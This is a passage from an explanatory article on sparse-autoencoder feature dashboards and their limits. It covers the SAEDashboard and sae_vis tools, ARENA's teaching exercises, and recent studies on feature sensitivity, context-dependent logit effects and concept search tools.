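ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) f_1 + W_dec(2→ℓ) f_2 + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

Here f_1 is the list of first-layer feature activations, and W_dec(1→ℓ) is the matrix of directions those features write to layer ℓ. The offsets are omitted for simplicity.

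A CLT feature therefore has several decoder directions, which complicates the logit table. In GPT-2 small, a feature in layer 5 writes to layers 5 to 11 and has seven directions. To get its full direct effect on the logits, one would add these directions and multiply the sum by the unembedding matrix. The developers don't specify in their description whether SAEDashboard does this or uses only one direction, so the logit table for a CLT feature may show only part of its direct effect.

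The CLT support described on PyPI has other limits. Each run covers only one layer. The software can load CLTs only from local files, not directly from Hugging Face. Users have to supply a configuration file and, for some CLTs, the mean and standard deviation of each layer's inputs. They may also need to look up the hook point's name, because SAEDashboard reads activations with TransformerLens, a library that has its own names for places in a model.

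### The current release and the prompt-centric view

The latest release on PyPI in April 2026 was 0.7.3. Its description covers only the feature-centric view, and the example saves only that kind of page. Version 0.6.3 still had McDougall's description, which also covered the prompt-centric view. The code for that view may still be in the package, since the fork started from a version of sae_vis that had it.

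Like the prompt-centric view, Neuronpedia's search by passage ranks features using the user's text. It covers the SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts and uses only one of the view's metrics, how strongly each feature fires on the text. A researcher who wants to rank features by their effect on the loss would need sae_vis or their own code.

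## How researchers and students use the dashboards, and what the dashboards miss

Students on an AI safety course learn how feature dashboards work by programming the panels themselves. Researchers mostly use finished dashboards to decide what a feature means. Both end up with a hypothesis about the feature, and studies from 2025 and 2026 found that such hypotheses can fail in ways the dashboard doesn't show.

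### Building the panels in ARENA

McDougall founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, in May and June 2026, and 26 people completed the course. Its former participants include scholars from MATS, a separate programme in which newcomers do AI safety research under a mentor. Bloom, who wrote SAELens, was in a MATS cohort mentored by Neel Nanda.

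McDougall wrote the first SAE exercises for ARENA's third run. After talking to Nanda and others in MATS's interpretability streams, McDougall made them public in late 2023 as *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*. Five of the seven sets are about superposition. In the other two, students train SAEs on a toy model and interpret an SAE trained on a transformer.

A revision in October 2024 added much more material on real language models. In its longest part, students load SAEs with SAELens, look at features on Neuronpedia, and then write code to reproduce the components of a dashboard. They also search for the features that matter in a known task, such as predicting that "Mary" comes next in "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In later exercises, they train SAEs with SAELens.

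McDougall names SAELens and Neuronpedia in summaries of the course, but not sae_vis. The library probably contributed to the course anyway, since the training exercises include SAEs for OthelloGPT and for attention layer outputs, the two kinds McDougall added to sae_vis in version 0.3.0.

The current edition dates from early 2026. In *New ARENA material* (2026), McDougall says that the SAE exercises had become very long and that there are now two sets. Section 1.3.3, which presumably includes the dashboard exercises, covers individual SAEs and how to use them. Section 1.4.2 covers how features affect one another. McDougall also suggests that students use language models to work faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile, so fewer may now write the panel code by hand. In the eighth run, students covered SAEs and about ten other topics in a five-day week.

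People also learn with these pages outside ARENA. *Keynote & Tutorial* (2024), from the computational neuroscience conference CCN, describes a session in which participants train an SAE on a toy model, analyse SAEs for small language models, and finally explore features on Neuronpedia.

### From a page to a hypothesis

One feature in McDougall's 2023 exercises is a good example of how to read a dashboard. It comes from a model that was trained on a lot of code, including code for Django, a Python framework for building websites.

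The highlighted tokens in the top examples are opening brackets, and the text before them is always related to Django. This suggests a feature for brackets in Django code, not brackets in general. The logit table shows that the feature strongly promotes the token "django", so it seems to predict "django" after an opening bracket and a quotation mark in Django code. This makes sense because Django settings files often list components with names like 'django.contrib.auth'. McDougall compares the feature to a skip-trigram, a pattern in which the current token and an earlier, non-adjacent one together predict the next.

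A reader can also check whether the prediction helps the model. McDougall thinks this feature reduces the model's loss a lot when it fires, because its prediction is very often right at high activations. Feature 7 in the same visualisation seems less useful because it often promotes a wrong token. McDougall suggests that other features may cancel out these wrong predictions, which a page about one feature wouldn't show.

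The Django hypothesis makes several predictions that go beyond the top examples:

- the feature shouldn't fire on brackets in code that has nothing to do with Django;
- it should fire on Django code that wasn't in the dataset;
- removing it should make "django" less likely wherever it fires.

The weaker examples on the page provide some evidence about the first prediction, and the ablation figures provide some about the third. The page contains almost no evidence about the second, because it includes only passages on which the feature fired.

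### What researchers have used the pages for

The research on attention layers by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues came out of MATS. They had people rate features from their dashboards and also used the dashboards to investigate individual features, such as the one that predicts "board". The visualiser they modified was probably McDougall's, since a researcher on attention SAEs later thanked McDougall. Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented on McDougall's announcement but didn't mention a particular project.

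Decode Research asks people who use SAEDashboard in their research to cite sae_vis as well. But researchers who read the pages on Neuronpedia tend to credit the website, so citations are a poor guide to how much the libraries contribute. Three papers show the kinds of use that are common:

- **Comparing features.** In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. They used Neuronpedia dashboards to check that features with similar decoder directions also looked alike. One such pair fired on the same inputs and promoted similar tokens. The larger SAE also had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one.
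- **Explaining a classifier.** For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers looked for the single feature that best predicted the right answer in each of many datasets, and had GPT-4o write an explanation of it. Some explanations fitted. The best feature for telling whether a historical figure was male, for example, fired on references to women. Others were wrong, and some features had no apparent connection to what their dataset was about. The paper names Neuronpedia's existing tools for writing explanations as a practical advantage of SAEs.
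- **Giving an example.** Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, link to a Neuronpedia page for a feature that fires on every token after a punctuation mark. They use it to illustrate that a feature can track a position or a function instead of a topic.

### Strong examples and weak firings

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher who had worked on SAEs, objects to calling it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". When the feature fires, the text is usually irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings. The name fits only at very high activations, which the researcher estimates from a graph are less than 10% of the total.

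How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. To make a model talk about the bridge, one can push the activation far above its normal range, where the name fits. Using a feature as a detector is harder. Suppose a feature for coding errors fires strongly on 100 tokens, 90 of them in faulty code, and weakly on another 900, of which 90 are also in faulty code. A detector that responds to any activation would catch all 180 tokens in faulty code but produce 820 false alarms. One that responds only to strong activations would produce just 10 false alarms but miss half of the 180.

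Dashboards include passages from lower activation levels, so a careful reader can notice if a feature's weak firings are about something different from its strong ones. But these passages don't show how common the weak firings are. As a simple fix, the post suggests printing each level's share of all firings next to its examples. Until dashboards do this, readers can get a rough idea from the activation histogram.

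In the replies, one of the researcher's former co-authors agrees that features shouldn't be named after their strongest firings, but argues that strong firings deserve more weight because removing them does more damage to the model's predictions. They also point out that weak firings can still matter if later parts of the model use them. The activation-weighted histogram gives strong firings more weight, but someone building a detector has to count every firing.

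### Texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't

A feature can also stay silent on text that looks just like its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with more weight on higher activations.
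2. Cut each passage down to the firing token and the ten tokens on either side.
3. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
4. Run the new texts through the model and count how many make the feature fire.

The resulting fraction is the feature's sensitivity. The language model's prompt doesn't include a written explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automated explanations made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The team thinks this is because the explanations were sometimes too general.

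When the method was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those (about 2% of the 1,347) fired on a fifth or fewer. A reader would probably find these features clear from their dashboards and wrongly expect them to fire on similar text.

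Some texts might have failed to activate their feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them badly. To check, the team had people compare texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed as indistinguishable from the real examples. Real examples got that rating 83% of the time, so most of the failures seem to be due to the features rather than the texts. The test was small, though, and at least one rater was an author of the paper.

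The 6% figure covers only the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features that passed two filters. Each feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and to keep firing on at least 90% of its passages after they were shortened. The study therefore leaves out rare features and those that depend on longer contexts.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get larger. In Gemma Scope, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one takes over. A "maths" feature might not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead. The maths feature's dashboard would still look fine, since its examples would not include algebra.

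### Logit effects that change with the context

A logit table gives one list of promoted tokens for all contexts. Hoang and colleagues tested whether removing a feature has a consistent effect on the logits. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, that read the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, roughly halfway through the model.

For each context in which a feature fires, they run the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from that reconstruction without the feature. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect, Δ. Using the reconstruction both times keeps the SAE's errors out of the comparison. Removing the feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction at the SAE, so any change in the direction of Δ between contexts comes from later processing.

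With n contexts, their main measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

If all the effects point the same way, C is 1. With three contexts, C is 1/3 if two effects point the same way and the third is at right angles to them. The team also looked for more complicated patterns, such as effects that vary within a few shared dimensions.

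The largest group of features came from a task about which country a city is in. These features represent stored facts, so one might expect their effects to be stable. The table covers those with at least eight measurable effects.

| SAE type | Features analysed | One consistent direction | A few shared dimensions or similar | Opposite or several directions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
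| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features had one consistent direction. The team also selected 239 features that fire reliably during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only three of those had a consistent direction. That is less surprising, because a feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no single logit table could describe it.

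A reader who dismisses features because their logit tables make no sense could miss an important part of how the model does a task. In one task, the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which words. Removing nine such features of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

Logit tables can still be useful despite these results. C compares effects across the entire vocabulary, so a feature could reliably promote the same ten tokens, which are what a dashboard reader mostly cares about, while its effects on thousands of others vary. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and the researchers chose features for their role in particular tasks. Still, for a feature halfway through a model, the table is better treated as a guess about the feature's effect and checked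 by ablating the feature on several different prompts.

### Finding the right feature

Readers can make these checks only once they have found the right page. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConceptViz* that existing feature browsers give too little help with finding it. Researchers usually start with a concept, but have to choose among dozens of SAEs and then read through disconnected passages for one feature after another. The team also says the browsers lack a systematic way to get from a concept to a test of the model's behaviour.

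ConceptViz starts from a concept that the user types in. It ranks the SAEs for different layers by how well their features' explanations match it, shows the features on a map, and lets the user test a feature on new text or use it to steer the model. It builds on dashboard data, namely Neuronpedia's passages and automated explanations, and inherits any errors in them.

Its most useful addition is a chart that compares how strongly a feature fires on each passage with how well the passage matches the explanation. In one example, the explanation was "references to plants and plant-related topics", but the chart showed a passage with a high activation and a poor match, in which "plant" meant a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds partly to the word itself, which the explanation had left out.

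Li and colleagues tested the system with 12 computer science students, who all knew something about SAEs. Each had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. But the study had no comparison group using an ordinary dashboard, and the team didn't report whether the students' interpretations were correct, so it doesn't show that the system helped them understand features better.

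*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that takes another approach to the same problem. It lists features in a table that users can sort and filter, with the classifier's error rate on the texts that activate each one. Someone investigating the classifier's mistakes can therefore start with the features most associated with them. The researchers tested SAEfarer with five PhD students, mainly to learn how usable it was and what to improve.

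Better search can't help if the SAE has no feature for the concept. The post on Claude 3 Sonnet compares Anthropic's published lists of safety-relevant features for two SAEs, and finds counterparts in the larger SAE for only 7 of 22 features in the smaller one. A commenter replied that the lists weren't exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the larger SAE would find at least some of the others. Neither side could settle the question without access to all of the larger SAE's features.
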